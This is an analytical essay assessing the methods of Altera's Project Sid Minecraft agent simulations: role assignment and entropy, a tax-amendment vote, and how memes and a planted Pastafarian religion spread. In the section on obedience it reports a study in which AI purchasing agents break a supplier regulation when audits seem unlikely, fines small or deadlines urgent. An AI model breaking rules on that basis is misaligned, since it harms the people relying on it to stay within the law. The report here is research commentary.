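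Altera acknowledges that some sets of goals fit more than one role. GPT-4o labeled one agent an engineer because its goal was to use advanced farming techniques, such as an automated farm, but "farmer" would also have been correct. An explorer who gathered rare objects for the village museum could have been called a curator. Some of the variety in the results therefore comes from GPT-4o's choice of job titles.

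*Project Sid* reports that guards and builders crafted fences, although the printed prompt forbids agents to become builders. The agents may have ignored the ban, or GPT-4o may have labeled agents as builders because they were collecting materials for other people's buildings. Altera may also have used a different version of the prompt in some runs.

The labels matched what agents did in the game. Artists picked flowers, farmers gathered seeds and prepared land, and fishers made fishing rods and boats. This is a useful result because language-model agents often announce one thing and do another. It shows that Sid's agents could turn a broad aim into suitable actions. But the label and the actions both come from the same goal sentence, so the match does not show that an agent had become a farmer in any deeper sense.

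Altera's chart of the actions makes it hard to judge how strong the pattern was, for two reasons. First, the company scaled the counts both within each role and across roles to stop very common actions from dominating, which can make rare actions look more significant than they are. If one fisher builds a single boat and nobody else builds any, boat building will seem to belong entirely to fishers. Second, it is unclear how many simulations the chart covers. According to the caption, it covers one simulation of 30 agents, but the main text refers to three simulations. If there was only one, some roles might have had only one or two agents.

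### What role entropy measures

Altera summarized the variety of roles in a village with a statistic called entropy. If p₁ is the share of agents in one role, p₂ the share in the next and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

If 30 agents divide evenly among six roles, each role's share is 1/6 and the entropy is log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. If all 30 are farmers, the entropy is 0. If every agent has a different role, the entropy reaches its maximum of log₂ 30, or about 4.91 bits.

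The result depends on which job titles GPT-4o assigns. If a village has five agents in each of six roles, and GPT-4o labels the engineers as farmers, the count becomes ten farmers and four other groups of five. The entropy of the village's roles then falls from 2.58 to 2.25 bits, even though the agents' behavior is the same.

Entropy also doesn't measure how long agents keep their roles. If the 30 agents drew lots every minute and exchanged jobs, there would always be five agents in each role and the entropy would stay at 2.58 bits, even though nobody would have a job in the usual sense. *Project Sid* reports that the roles of agents without social modules were both short-lived and alike, and that the entropy reflects this, but entropy can reflect only that they were alike. For persistence, Altera relies on a chart of each agent's role over time and gives no figure for how often agents changed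 roles.

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured persistence separately in *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, which simulated 18 agents dividing their labor among three resources over 30 rounds. They calculated a "lock-in" score for the division of labor directly from the simulation's logs, without asking a language model to name each agent's job. Over five runs of each condition, the score leveled off at 0.972 when the agents had balanced skills and 0.985 when different groups were good at different things.

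Ji and colleagues also found that the division of labor stabilized even when they altered the agents' social and emotional reasoning. Their agents normally announce their plans to their community every round. The result fits the idea that agents can divide up work if they know what others intend to do, even without an elaborate model of what others feel.

Another approach tests whether it helps to know which agent is which. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) gave groups of ten agents a guessing game. Each agent named a number, and the group won if the numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's guesses and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all responded the same way, the total overshot the target in one direction and then the other, so it helped if some agents adjusted more than others.

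Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions and checked whether a statistical model predicted the guesses better when it included each agent's identity. Without personas, the agents differed only through noise and temporary drift. Personas produced stable differences, which became sharper when Riedl also told the agents to think about what the others might do.

Riedl's method of shuffling agents' identities would work well for testing whether Sid's agents keep their roles. A researcher could shuffle the role labels among the 30 agents at each time step, which would leave the entropy unchanged but destroy any persistence. If the real agents kept their roles for much longer than the shuffled ones, the persistence would be real, though it might still come from the instruction to keep unfinished goals.

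### Why dividing up the work is a real result

Thirty copies of one model with the same instructions could easily all have become farmers, because language models are bad at choosing differently from copies of themselves. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 language models to name things such as a letter of the alphabet or a city. Some had to give the same answer as an unseen partner, and others a different one. When the aim was to differ, pairs of people gave the same answer 3.5 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for two copies of the same language model. Two players picking letters at random would match about 4 percent of the time.

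The models often understood the task and reasoned that they should choose something obscure, but then they chose the same thing as each other. Ballestero and colleagues point out that players who cannot communicate need to be different to begin with or good at choosing at random. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made little difference on average.

The prompts for Sid's agents included what others were doing, so an agent could see that the village had plenty of farmers and go to the mine instead. When Altera removed the module that builds profiles of other agents, the agents ended up with similar roles, as one would expect of copies of the same model working without that information. This makes the ablation more convincing than the list of occupations. Three simulations per condition are few, but the result has a plausible mechanism and matches what others have found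 about identical models.

The agents began to differ as soon as they stood in different places, met different people or received different random draws from the model, so they did not need different personalities to diverge. *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities* (2024) describes a simpler case, in which ten agents with no initial personality or memories moved around a grid and exchanged messages with those nearby. At first they differed only in their positions, but the messages they received led them to different actions and memories. Role-taking is also not unique to Altera's software. According to *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026), the four Gemini agents that finished the game settled into roles too.

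In Sid, small differences could have become jobs in three steps. First, one agent happens to write a farming goal slightly before the others. The others then see a farmer in their summaries, and some choose a different way to help the village. Finally, the prompt's instruction to stick with an unfinished goal keeps each agent in its job. If so, the variety comes from information about other agents and lasts largely because of the prompt.

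The ablation does not show whether agents chose their jobs by reasoning about which ones still needed doing. Agents in different parts of a village meet different people, so their summaries differ, and different text can lead a model to different goals even without such reasoning. Altera could have tested this by giving each agent summaries from some other village, which would be just as varied but useless for dividing up the work. If those agents had still spread out over many roles, the agents in the original experiment were probably not responding to gaps in the village's workforce.

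### Soldiers, artists and the missing comparisons

Altera also ran villages whose community goal was to create either a military society with strong defenses or an artistic one with thriving culture. Scouts and strategists appeared only in the military villages, and curators and collectors only in the artistic ones. The villages differed only in the sentence stating the community goal, so this is one of the cleanest comparisons in *Project Sid*, and it shows the effect of that sentence. GPT-4o's training data includes a great deal about armies and museums, so an agent with a military goal would not need any experience of village life to think of becoming a scout.

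Altera could have easily checked how much the simulation added by asking GPT-4o to list 30 suitable occupations for each of the three community goals. If the lists resembled the roles in the villages, living in Minecraft affected which agent took which job but had little effect on what the jobs were. Running the villages without the memories of pasture, cave and farmland would show how much the surroundings influenced the occupations.

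Explaining why the agents kept their roles requires a separate comparison, with the same agents and the same information about others but no instruction to keep an unfinished goal. If the agents then changed jobs much more often, the instruction was the main reason they had kept them. If they still kept their jobs, there was another reason, perhaps their memories of farming or the fact that other agents now thought of them as farmers.

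Altera could have deleted the social goals after ten minutes, stopped the software from writing new ones and watched whether the farmers kept planting seeds. Even if they had, this would not show that an agent had acquired a farmer's disposition, because its current goal would still have appeared in its prompt.

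## The tax experiment: did agents change their minds or follow a new text?

In its tax experiment, Altera let the software replace the tax law, a text all the agents shared, halfway through some runs and blocked the replacement in others. This came close to deleting a farmer's goal to see whether the farming would stop, a test Altera never ran. Comparing the agents' payments between the two kinds of run can show how much their behavior depended on the wording of the law and how much on anything they had picked up from ten minutes of political argument.

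### Twenty minutes of taxes

Each run had 29 agents. Twenty-five constituents paid tax and voted, and three influencers campaigned either for or against taxation. An election manager handled the administrative work from a remote spot, with instructions to take no actions in the game.

The law, which Altera called a constitution, required constituents to put 20 percent of their belongings into a community chest. *Project Sid* prints the configuration of one constituent, Builder Axel, who started with 30 stone, 20 planks and 10 oak logs. If every item counts equally, his first payment would be 12 of his 60 items. If he gathered nothing new, he would have about 20 left after five payments.

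Taxes fell due every two minutes, when the agents received a signal and had 20 seconds to bring their items to the chests. Between collections they scattered to gather resources, though in several runs a guard chose to stay by the chests. The guard had no duty to punish anyone, because Altera left out law enforcement to keep the experiment simpler to build.

The timetable below follows the methods section of *Project Sid*.

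| Time in seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 to 600 | Five tax windows under the 20 percent law, the last ending at 600 |
| 300 | Constituents and influencers give feedback on the law |
| 360 | The election manager turns the feedback into amendments |
| 420 | Constituents vote |
| 480 | The count and the rewriting of the law are complete |
| 600 | All agents receive the new law |
| 600 to 1,200 | Five more tax windows |

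Altera ran three versions of the experiment. In the full version, the agents had all their modules and could amend the law. In the frozen version, they gave feedback as usual but the law stayed the same. In the reduced version, the law could change, but the agents lacked several modules, including those for social awareness and goals. Altera ran each version four times with pro-tax influencers and four times with anti-tax ones, for 24 runs in total.

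Before the ten-minute mark, constituents paid about 20 percent on average, as the law required. The next table shows what happened to payments afterward.

| Version | With anti-tax influencers | With pro-tax influencers |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Fell | Rose |
| Frozen law | No change | No change |
| Reduced agents | Rose | Rose |

In one anti-tax run, the agents replaced the 20 percent rate with a range of 5 to 10 percent, and average payments fell to 9 percent. An agent that had come to dislike taxes could lawfully have paid 5 percent, so an average near the top of the range suggests that the agents were trying to comply rather than pay as little as possible. This is weak evidence, because agents can't hand over part of an item. An agent with eight items, for example, has to pay either nothing or at least 12.5 percent.

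### How "5-10%" got into the law

Altera published the trait text of one influencer from each side. Thorin, a warrior and community leader, thinks 20 percent is "incredibly high" and that the rate "should be around 5-10%". According to his trait text, he also approaches other agents and discusses the tax system in detail. Lira, a miner, wants a rate of at least 25 percent and considers it "extremely selfish to not pay taxes".

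The new legal tax rate in the anti-tax run is the same as the rate in Thorin's trait text. He may have persuaded the constituents, who then asked for it. But the influencers also gave feedback, and under the election manager's printed prompt, GPT-4o had to write amendments that "reflect all thought processes and opinions". The rate could therefore have reached the ballot through three influencers' comments among 28, even if they had convinced nobody.

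The wording of the feedback prompt also favors change. It opens with a neutral request for the agent's thoughts on the constitution, but continues with "What should change? What do you think limits you?" A constituent happy with the law would have had to reject the premise of both questions.

The constituents then voted yes or no on each amendment, or abstained, without giving reasons. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, listed the amendments that had passed, and GPT-4o rewrote the law to include them. Since only constituents voted, some of them must have supported the lower rate. But *Project Sid* gives no vote counts, so the amendment may have passed narrowly or with almost everyone in favor.

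A vote can also depend heavily on how the ballot presents a proposal. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, simulated groups of five agents that shared a fishery and wrote their own laws as short computer programs. When fish ran short, some agents proposed expelling a member. Rehm presented versions of one of these proposed laws to eight models. It passed 8 percent of the time when the expulsion was immediate and the ballot named the victim, but 55 percent of the time when the expulsion would happen only in a future crisis. Showing the voters the law's full code did not eliminate the difference.

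A yes vote in Sid is therefore weak evidence that an agent had a settled opinion about taxes. Altera could have tested this by having the constituents vote on the same amendment worded two ways, such as cutting the tax to 5 to 10 percent and letting citizens keep 90 to 95 percent of their belongings. If the votes had differed much, the agents would have been responding largely to GPT-4o's wording.

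### Payments under a frozen law

The version with the law frozen is the most informative part of the experiment. Its constituents met the same kinds of influencers and gave feedback on the law, but their payments stayed constant. For the first several minutes, constituents could not have told this version from the full one, so their opinions presumably shifted about as much in both. Yet payments changed only when the law did. If the campaign had given constituents a view of taxation that guided their payments, payments under pro-tax and anti-tax influencers should have diverged even with the law frozen.

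The full version contains a similar comparison, which Altera does not discuss. Constituents voted at 420 seconds but did not receive the new law until 600, and two tax windows ended in between. During those windows in an anti-tax run, agents had just voted for lower taxes but still had the text of the 20 percent law. If they had started paying 10 percent right after the vote, the average over the first five windows would have been 16 percent, but Altera reports roughly 20.

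Payment therefore followed the text of the law. Opinions may still have changed, since a constituent could have developed a firm dislike of taxation and obeyed the law anyway. Its payments would look the same as those of an agent with no opinion.

To find out whether agents changed their minds, Altera would have had to ask them at least twice, but in the published design the software asked for their thoughts on the law only once, after five minutes of campaigning. *Project Sid* describes sentiment as "veering" toward the influencers' side, but it bases this on a comparison between runs with different influencers and gives no figures for the shift. Axel's trait text covers building and where to get materials but does not mention taxes, so he may have had no opinion to change.

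Twenty minutes may also have been too short for opinions to affect behavior. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured models' stated beliefs and their choices of action separately. After debates about moral dilemmas and safety, GPT-5's stated beliefs had shifted in 54.7 percent of cases and its choices of action in 40.6 percent. Claude 4 Sonnet's choices of action shifted more often than its stated beliefs, at 40.0 percent and 24.9 percent. In tests of one-sided persuasion lasting two to ten rounds, stated beliefs changed early, while behavior changed much more in the longer conversations.

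A Sid constituent may have exchanged only a few messages with an influencer before the vote, so a longer campaign might have affected payments even under a frozen law. But the models that Geng and colleagues tested were free to act on their new beliefs, whereas a Sid constituent had a law specifying what to pay. Choices the law left open would have been more revealing, such as whether constituents who had listened to Lira put extra items in the chest or scolded neighbors who paid late.

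### The case for social influence

The experiment is better evidence that agents follow collective rules and can influence one another to change them, which is what Altera set out to show. In the full version, every run started with the same law, and the two sets of runs differed in their influencers. The law moved in opposite directions in the two sets, and payments moved with it. Each set had only four runs, but chance is unlikely to produce such a consistent split.

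This claim doesn't depend much on whether the influencers persuaded constituents or got their own proposals onto the ballot. Either way, a few agents' views changed a rule that 25 others then obeyed. Human politics often works this way, since people may live under a law for years without coming to believe in it.

Altera wrote the influencers' opinions in advance, and whether that is a flaw depends on what the experiment is meant to show. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 social simulations with language models, reports that 50.6 percent of the prompts imposed constraints that predetermined the outcome, though it does not reject every assigned personality. Making most agents very selfish would spoil a general study of how agents share money, but would be fine in a study of how selfish agents share it. By that standard, scripted campaigners are acceptable in a test of whether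 campaigners can sway a vote, but they would be a poor basis for a claim that agents developed political factions on their own.

Yang acknowledged this part of the design, telling Mitchell, "We put in these influencers." Altera also prompted its agents to be pro-social, so the constituents' openness to persuasion was at least partly built in.

A set of runs without influencers would be the most helpful comparison, because Altera's data do not show how constituents would have voted if left alone. The reduced version suggests that this matters, since payments rose there even with anti-tax influencers. Altera concludes that influence could not spread properly without the missing modules.

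The influencers may have failed to persuade anyone simply because they could not speak. One passage in *Project Sid* lists the removed components as the social, goal and grounding modules. Another says the reduced agents had only memory, skill execution and the cognitive controller. If the second description is accurate, the influencers had no talking module.

This does not explain why payments rose. GPT-4o may tend to support higher taxes when prompted to consider what would benefit the community. If so, the pro-tax influencers in the full version were arguing for something their constituents already tended to support. Or the reduced agents may have gathered less, so that the same payment was a larger share of what they owned, as six items are 10 percent of 60 but 20 percent of 30. Altera does not report which tax rates these runs adopted, so readers cannot tell whether the agents were obeying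 a higher rate or paying more than they owed.

### Obedience as the model's default

If Yang is right that the idea "if there's a law, I should follow it" came with the language model, the constituents didn't need any experience of village life to pay their 20 percent in tax.

Later work on other models supports him. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. A state regulation required certified suppliers, which charged nearly twice as much as the others. When the prompt stated this as a requirement and mentioned no fine, ten models always complied, and the other two did so 96 and 83 percent of the time. Sid's constituents similarly had a law in their prompts and nobody to punish them for breaking it.

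But this obedience broke down easily when the prompt changed. Gemini 3 Flash went from 100 percent compliance to 34 percent when the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine small. The model apparently began to treat the fine as a price for breaking the rule. When the prompt stated that a regulation existed but didn't command anything, Gemini complied only 40 percent of the time. Adding an urgent deadline to that weaker wording and a small fine reduced compliance to 9 percent or less in all twelve models.

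The exact wording of Sid's law could therefore matter a great deal, but Altera published only a simplified paraphrase. It also did not publish the prompt that led agents to pay. The law appears in the feedback and voting prompts, and every agent received the updated version, so agents presumably also had it when they decided what to pay. If the tax signal stated the rate, an agent could have paid the right amount without considering the law.

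Altera did not vary enforcement, though doing so can be informative. In *Law in Silico*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 10,000 simulated people a choice between two legal actions and a crime, such as stealing from a luxury shop, and varied what each person believed about punishment. Crime rose sharply when the prompt indicated that offenders rarely got into trouble, and fell as the expected punishment became more severe. These were single answers to written scenarios, whereas Sid's agents faced ten tax windows in a row. A constituent could have seen a neighbor skip a payment without being punished. If it had then stopped paying, it would have learned something from experience that was not in the law.

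Altera could have tested whether paying had become a habit by skipping one tax signal after eight or nine payments. A constituent with the habit might still bring items to the chest on time. If nobody came, the payments depended largely on the signal.

An unreasonable law would have tested Yang's explanation more directly. Every tax rate that Altera mentions is one GPT-4o could have seen in descriptions of real countries. If the law had instead required constituents to throw a fifth of their food into a lake, agents that complied would have been following it because it was the law. If they had refused, agents in the original experiment probably paid partly because GPT-4o treats taxes as reasonable.

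Finally, Altera kept the influencers in the village for the whole run, so it could not tell whether their arguments had a lasting effect. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tested whether persuasion lasts in *Persuasion Propagation*. They argued against a model's stated position, asked it eight unrelated questions, and then asked for its position again. With logical arguments, GPT-4.1-nano changed its position and kept the new one in 63 percent of trials, and in another 21 percent it changed and then changed back. But it also changed and kept the new position in 52 percent of trials in a baseline with no persuasive tactic, so much of the apparent lasting persuasion was not due to the arguments.

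Jeong and colleagues also found that agents took 56 percent longer over web research after a persuasive conversation on an unrelated topic than in the baseline. But the agents that were easiest to persuade were not reliably the ones whose work changed most, so a change in an agent's stated opinion is a poor guide to how much its behavior will change.

In Sid, Altera could have removed Thorin after the vote, let the constituents farm and mine for an hour, and then asked them about taxes again. It would also have needed to ask constituents in a village without influencers, since answers might have drifted just as far without a campaign.

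## The single 500-agent run: memes and the spread of Pastafarianism

Altera's claims about culture and religion come from a simulation of 500 agents that lasted 9,000 seconds, or two and a half hours. Ideas had to pass from agent to agent, because the simulation had no shared text like the law that spread a few agents' opinions to everyone else in the tax experiment.

Altera analyzed this run instead of its thousand-agent ones because server problems had left some agents in those larger runs unresponsive. Those agents could neither pick up ideas nor pass them on, so any record of which ideas had spread to whom would partly have reflected server faults.

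### Six towns and twenty priests

Altera spread the agents over an area of 1,000 by 1,200 blocks with six towns: Sunny Glade, Woodhaven, Clearwater, Meadowbrook, Hilltop and Riverbend. Each town was a circle with a radius of 50 blocks, and 33 agents started at random positions inside it. The other 302 agents started in the countryside. The towns therefore began with one agent per 238 square blocks, about 16 times the density of the countryside. Every agent knew the names and rough locations of all six towns, and agents often moved between them.

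A language model generated the agents' personalities, which covered a wide range of social types. The exceptions were 20 Pastafarian priests. *Project Sid* prints the trait text of one priest, Norman, and all four sentences name the Church of the Flying Spaghetti Monster. Norman "cannot help but continue to invite others" and has a talent for reframing other people's interests so that they will want to join.

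All 20 Pastafarian priests started in Meadowbrook. The figures for town and countryside add up to 500 only if the town's 33 inhabitants include the priests, so Pastafarians appear to have made up about 60 percent of the town, compared with 4 percent of the whole population. The other 13 inhabitants almost certainly heard about the religion.

### How goals became "memes"

Altera uses the word "meme" for an open-ended idea that agents come up with themselves, unlike the religion, which Altera planted. To find these memes, it had a language model summarize each agent's intentions in chronological order and include keywords for "common ideas, themes, memes, group names, etc." Altera then condensed the summaries into 13 themes with keywords such as "eco", "dance" and "meditation", and counted how often the keywords appeared.

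*Project Sid* is unclear about whether Altera counted memes in the agents' speech or in their goals. The main text describes turning the agents' conversations into memes, and a map of the run colors agents by whether their recent speech contained one. But according to the methods section, Altera searched each agent's history of goals. The difference matters because agents can hear each other's speech, whereas a goal is private unless the agent mentions it or acts on it, or the software summarizes it for the agent's neighbors. Many agents in a town could have planned pranks without any of them getting the idea from another.

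Counting goals could also give a few agents a lot of weight. If the software rewrote goals every 5 to 10 seconds, as in the job experiment, and Altera counted every version, a single agent that wanted to plant trees for an hour could have added 360 to 720 mentions of ecology, while twenty agents that each brought up the subject once would have added 20.

The keyword "eco" could also have produced false matches, because its letters occur in "become", "second", "decorate" and "economy". Altera does not mention whether it searched for whole words. If it didn't, the ecology count would have been inflated in every town, though this would not by itself explain why one town had a higher count than another.

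The first theme on the list is the Church of the Flying Spaghetti Monster, which Altera had written into 20 agents' traits. The second is pasta-themed gatherings, which the description connects to the church. The last is "Oak Log Crafting Syndrome", an error in which agents relied too heavily on one material. This software fault probably appears among the cultural trends because the summarizing model had instructions to look for reasoning errors and loops.

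However, many agents evidently had the same habit with oak logs, and there is no reason to think they learned it from one another. They ran on the same model and software, so they could all have made the same mistake independently. The same could be true of more attractive themes, such as talent shows and meditation circles, because copies of a language model often give the same answer even when their task is to give different ones. The "virtual" town halls on the list more likely came from GPT-4o's training data about online communities than from events in the village, since villagers in Minecraft have no obvious use for a virtual meeting.

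### Ecology in Woodhaven, pranks in Clearwater

Altera published theme counts for three of the six towns. Agents in Woodhaven talked a lot about ecology, while pranks were popular in Clearwater. Each town had several themes at once, which rose and fell at different times. Altera concludes that different societies pass on memes independently.

Woodhaven's setting is a simpler explanation for the popularity of ecology there. The agents' starting memories described Woodhaven as a village in a forest, and Clearwater and Meadowbrook as villages on plains. A language model told that it lives in a forest village called Woodhaven needs little prompting from other agents to propose a tree-planting day. Riverbend would have been a good comparison, because the agents' memories placed it in a dark forest. If ecology had been popular there too, the trees would probably have been the reason, but Altera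 gives no counts for Riverbend or two of the other towns.

Some of the differences between towns may have come from their villagers' personalities. One random group of 33 villagers can easily include a few more jokers than another, which could account for the pranks in Clearwater that the forest does not explain.

Altera also found significantly fewer memes in the countryside than in the towns, even after adjusting for the number of agents. It takes this as evidence that memes need a threshold level of population density and social interaction to spread. But comparing crowded towns with a nearly empty countryside cannot distinguish a threshold from a gradual increase with density. Altera would have needed towns of several different sizes to do that.

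The gap could also have other explanations. Rural agents had fewer neighbors to talk to, so they probably talked less, and an agent that talks less uses fewer keywords of every kind. Adjusting for the number of agents does not correct for this, but dividing by the number of words spoken would. Many of the themes also involve group activities, such as dance parties, which an isolated agent has little reason to plan even if the idea has reached it.

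### A count that can only rise

Altera tracked the spread of the religion by searching the agents' chat for four terms. It counted an agent that said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" as a "direct convert", and one that said only "pasta" or "spaghetti" as an "indirect convert". Agents could move from unconverted to indirect to direct, but never back.

Altera reports that the numbers of direct and indirect converts grew steadily and had not leveled off after two hours. Under its rules, however, neither the number of direct converts nor the total can fall. Only their rate of growth can vary, and both can keep rising even if the religion is not gaining ground.

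Suppose that each of the 480 agents who are not priests has a constant 0.2 percent chance per minute of echoing the word "Pastafarian". They might do so because a priest has just walked past. Nobody's beliefs change, and agents that have used the word are no more likely than others to use it again. After t minutes, the expected number of agents that have used it at least once is

480 × (1 − 0.998ᵗ)

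This gives about 54 "converts" after one hour and just over 102 after two. The next table compares the running total with the number of agents that used the word in the previous ten minutes.

| Minutes since the start | Expected agents that have ever used the word | Expected agents that used it in the last ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.0 | 9.5 |
| 60 | 54.3 | 9.5 |
| 90 | 79.1 | 9.5 |
| 120 | 102.5 | 9.5 |
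| 150 | 124.5 | 9.5 |

The right-hand column shows that the word is no more popular at the end of the run than after half an hour, although the rising total in the middle column looks like a growing religion. The total does not level off during the run because, at this rate, half of the agents would take almost six hours to say the word once.

The actual rate in Sid may well have increased as converts joined the priests in preaching. A chart of everyone who has ever used the word doesn't show this well, because it rises steadily whether or not the rate increased. A count over the last ten minutes could have fallen as well as risen, and it would have been easy to make from the same data.

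The rules also don't account for what the agents meant. An agent that tells Norman "I don't believe in your Spaghetti Monster" counts as a direct convert for the rest of the run, and so does one that asks him what a Pastafarian is. An agent that goes to every gathering but calls each one "Norman's feast" doesn't count as a convert.

Altera also plotted every message containing one of the terms, agent by agent, and found that some converts kept using "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" frequently. This is better evidence than the totals, because repeated use is harder to dismiss as agents briefly repeating what they had just heard. The words may have entered these agents' notes and goals, which the software then fed back to the model. But the priests may also have kept raising the subject, in which case the converts were just replying to them. Checking what the converts said once they were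 out of the priests' earshot would help to distinguish these explanations.

Yang told Mitchell that there is "no right answer" on how well agents build and spread culture. For example, it might be bad for a society if one agent could convince everybody else, since the idea might be misinformation. It also isn't obvious how many religions a society should have. These are fair points about what counts as progress, but researchers don't need to settle them to test whether an agent still talks about Pastafarianism an hour after it last met a priest.

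### Measuring where the words went

Altera also measured the religion's territory, which it defined as the area where other agents could hear at least one convert. This territory grew over time as priests and converts traveled to other towns.

This measure depends heavily on where the converts are. Ten converts gathered in one square cover little more ground than one does, but ten chopping wood far apart cover about ten times as much, even if none of them ever mentions the religion again. Since an agent that has once said "pasta" still counts as a convert, the territory can expand when agents who have lost interest in the religion travel to look for iron.

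Finally, Altera graphed who had exposed whom. For each convert, it marked the first time the agent heard a religious keyword before converting as the "critical" exposure, and any later ones as non-critical. This may be the most valuable part of the analysis, because it deals with how the words spread from agent to agent.

An exposure can count as "critical" without having caused the agent's interest, though. An agent may ignore the first priest it meets and take an interest only after talking to the fifth, but the first still counts as the critical exposure. Exposure was also close to universal in Meadowbrook. If each of the 20 priests mentioned the church once every five minutes, an agent within earshot of them all would hear about it four times a minute. Almost anything that agent said later, on any subject, would come after an exposure.

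To show that hearing the words made a difference, Altera would need to compare agents that had heard them with agents that had not. Exposure would be a plausible cause if, say, 30 percent of the first group went on to use the words and hardly any of the second did. *Project Sid* doesn't report these rates. It also doesn't report how many agents learned the words from a convert without ever meeting a priest, which would show whether the religion could spread without the 20 priests whose instructions kept it going.

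### Contagion or likeness

Even a complete record of who heard what would not be enough to tell whether agents influenced one another or behaved alike because similar agents tend to associate. This problem is well known from studies of human social networks. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate it by asking whether you would jump off a bridge if your friend Joey did.

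An observer who sees Joey jump off a bridge and then sees Ian jump can't tell from that alone why Ian jumped. Joey may have inspired him, which would be contagion. They may be friends because they both love thrills, in which case Ian might have jumped anyway. Or they may both have been on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940, when it was collapsing and jumping was safer than staying.

Homophily is the tendency of similar people to form ties. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) uses the term environmental confounding for cases in which connected people share surroundings that affect them both, as Ian and Joey would on the bridge. The forest around Woodhaven could have affected its inhabitants in this way.

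Shalizi and Thomas show that researchers cannot detect contagion by checking who acted first. If Ian and Joey are friends, what Joey did yesterday is evidence about his own hidden traits and, because friends tend to be alike, about Ian's too. Ian's traits affect what he does today, so Joey's past behavior helps predict Ian's later behavior even if Joey has no influence on him.

Shalizi and Thomas also tested a method that uses one-sided friendships, in which one person names another as a friend but is not named in return. If friends influence each other, the person named should affect the one who named them more than the other way round. They simulated a network of 400 people 5,000 times, with hidden traits and no influence. In about 77 percent of the simulations, the estimated effects still differed in the direction that would normally suggest influence.

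Suppose two villagers in Sid have trait text that makes them fun-loving, and both spend time in the town square because the parties are there. One mentions a pasta dinner, and five minutes later the other does too. Altera's graph would connect them, although the second villager might have been about to suggest a dinner anyway.

Conversely, copying can be mistaken for the effect of a personal trait. In another of Shalizi and Thomas's simulations, people repeatedly copied a randomly chosen neighbor, and neighbors tended to belong to the same social type. One choice came to be associated with one type, although type had no effect on what anyone chose. Later in the same run, the association reversed. So if most of Clearwater's pranksters had been cheerful, this would not show that cheerfulness made them play pranks. Cheerful agents might have been neighbors and copied one another.

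This kind of sorting occurs among AI agents. In *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) studied Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site where all the users are AI agents. Over about 18 weeks, the vocabularies of the 42 forums they analyzed grew apart, with the average difference between two forums rising from 0.39 to 0.52 on a standard measure. It looked as though each forum was teaching its members to talk in its own way.

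But Li and colleagues followed long-standing agents and found that their language did not converge. Newcomers instead chose forums where agents already wrote as they did, and agents that fit in stayed active longer. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), another study of Moltbook, similarly found that agents interacted a great deal without changing their behavior, and concluded that the amount of interaction is a poor sign of socialization.

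Sid's towns could have become different in the same way, because agents were free to move. A few nature lovers moving to Woodhaven would have raised its ecology count without persuading anyone. Moltbook is an imperfect guide to Sid, though, because its agents do not seem to have had a long-term memory of their own experiences. Sid's agents did, which gave them more scope to adapt to their neighbors. Following the same agents before and after they moved would show whether they adapted.

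This objection applies less to the religion than to the memes. Shalizi and Thomas point out that researchers usually cannot push Joey off the bridge to see whether Ian follows. Altera did something close to that when it gave the faith to 20 agents and left it out of the traits of the other 480. The first villagers to mention the Flying Spaghetti Monster are therefore unlikely to have been drawn to the priests by an existing devotion to it. The objection applies again to later villagers, because it is hard to know whether a particular villager caught the idea from a priest, another convert or both.

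Altera was unusually well placed to resolve these doubts. The difficulty with human networks comes from traits that researchers cannot observe, and Shalizi and Thomas show that it goes away if they can observe the traits that shape either people's behavior or their friendships. A Sid agent's traits are a few lines of text, and its prompt contains everything specific to that agent that the model received. Altera could have taken a prompt that led an agent to say "Spaghetti Monster", deleted what other agents had said about the church, and rerun it a hundred times. If the phrase no longer appeared, the agent had got it from the others.

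Outsiders cannot do this because Altera's public repository for *Project Sid* held the report, a short description and a picture, but no code, prompts from the run or chat logs.

### Transmission, with evolution left unmeasured

Even with these gaps, the run is good evidence of cultural transmission. Priests used the phrase "Spaghetti Monster" heavily from the start, and agents whose traits did not mention it began to use it too. A run without priests would have shown how often agents use the phrase anyway, but they probably almost never would. "Pasta" and "spaghetti" are weaker evidence, because a model might easily mention pasta when planning a village feast.

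Cultural evolution requires more than the spread of an idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* describes an influential approach that looks for the Darwinian properties of variation, heritability and selection. In Sid, this would mean that an idea had different versions, agents passed on the version they had learned, and some versions spread better than others because of what they were like.

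Some definitions of cultural evolution don't require selection. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, include random drift in socially learned behavior and give first names as an example. A name can become popular and then fade without being better than any other name. The rise and fall of the pranks and ecology memes in Sid's towns could have been drift of this kind.

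Altera's two analyses each supply half of the evidence needed. The theme counts tracked several ideas as they rose and fell, but they do not show that agents learned the ideas from one another. For the religion, Altera recorded who had heard the words from whom, but it treated the faith as a fixed doctrine and used a count that cannot fall. Altera could have made a much stronger case by building an exposure graph for pranks or counting the current users of each version of Pastafarianism.

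There may have been different versions of Pastafarianism. The list of themes includes pasta gatherings separately from the church, which suggests that some villagers liked the dinners without caring about the Flying Spaghetti Monster. If they had invited others to dinner without mentioning religion, a religious message would have become a social custom as it passed from agent to agent. Many human festivals have lost their religious content in much the same way.

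Altera's scoring would have hidden this. It counts an agent that talks only about pasta as partway to conversion, and an agent that begins by preaching remains a direct convert even if it later talks only about food. Some of the variation may also have come from Norman's instruction to reframe the church around other people's interests. That would lead him to offer a dancer a pasta dance party, so the message would change from listener to listener without any villager altering it.

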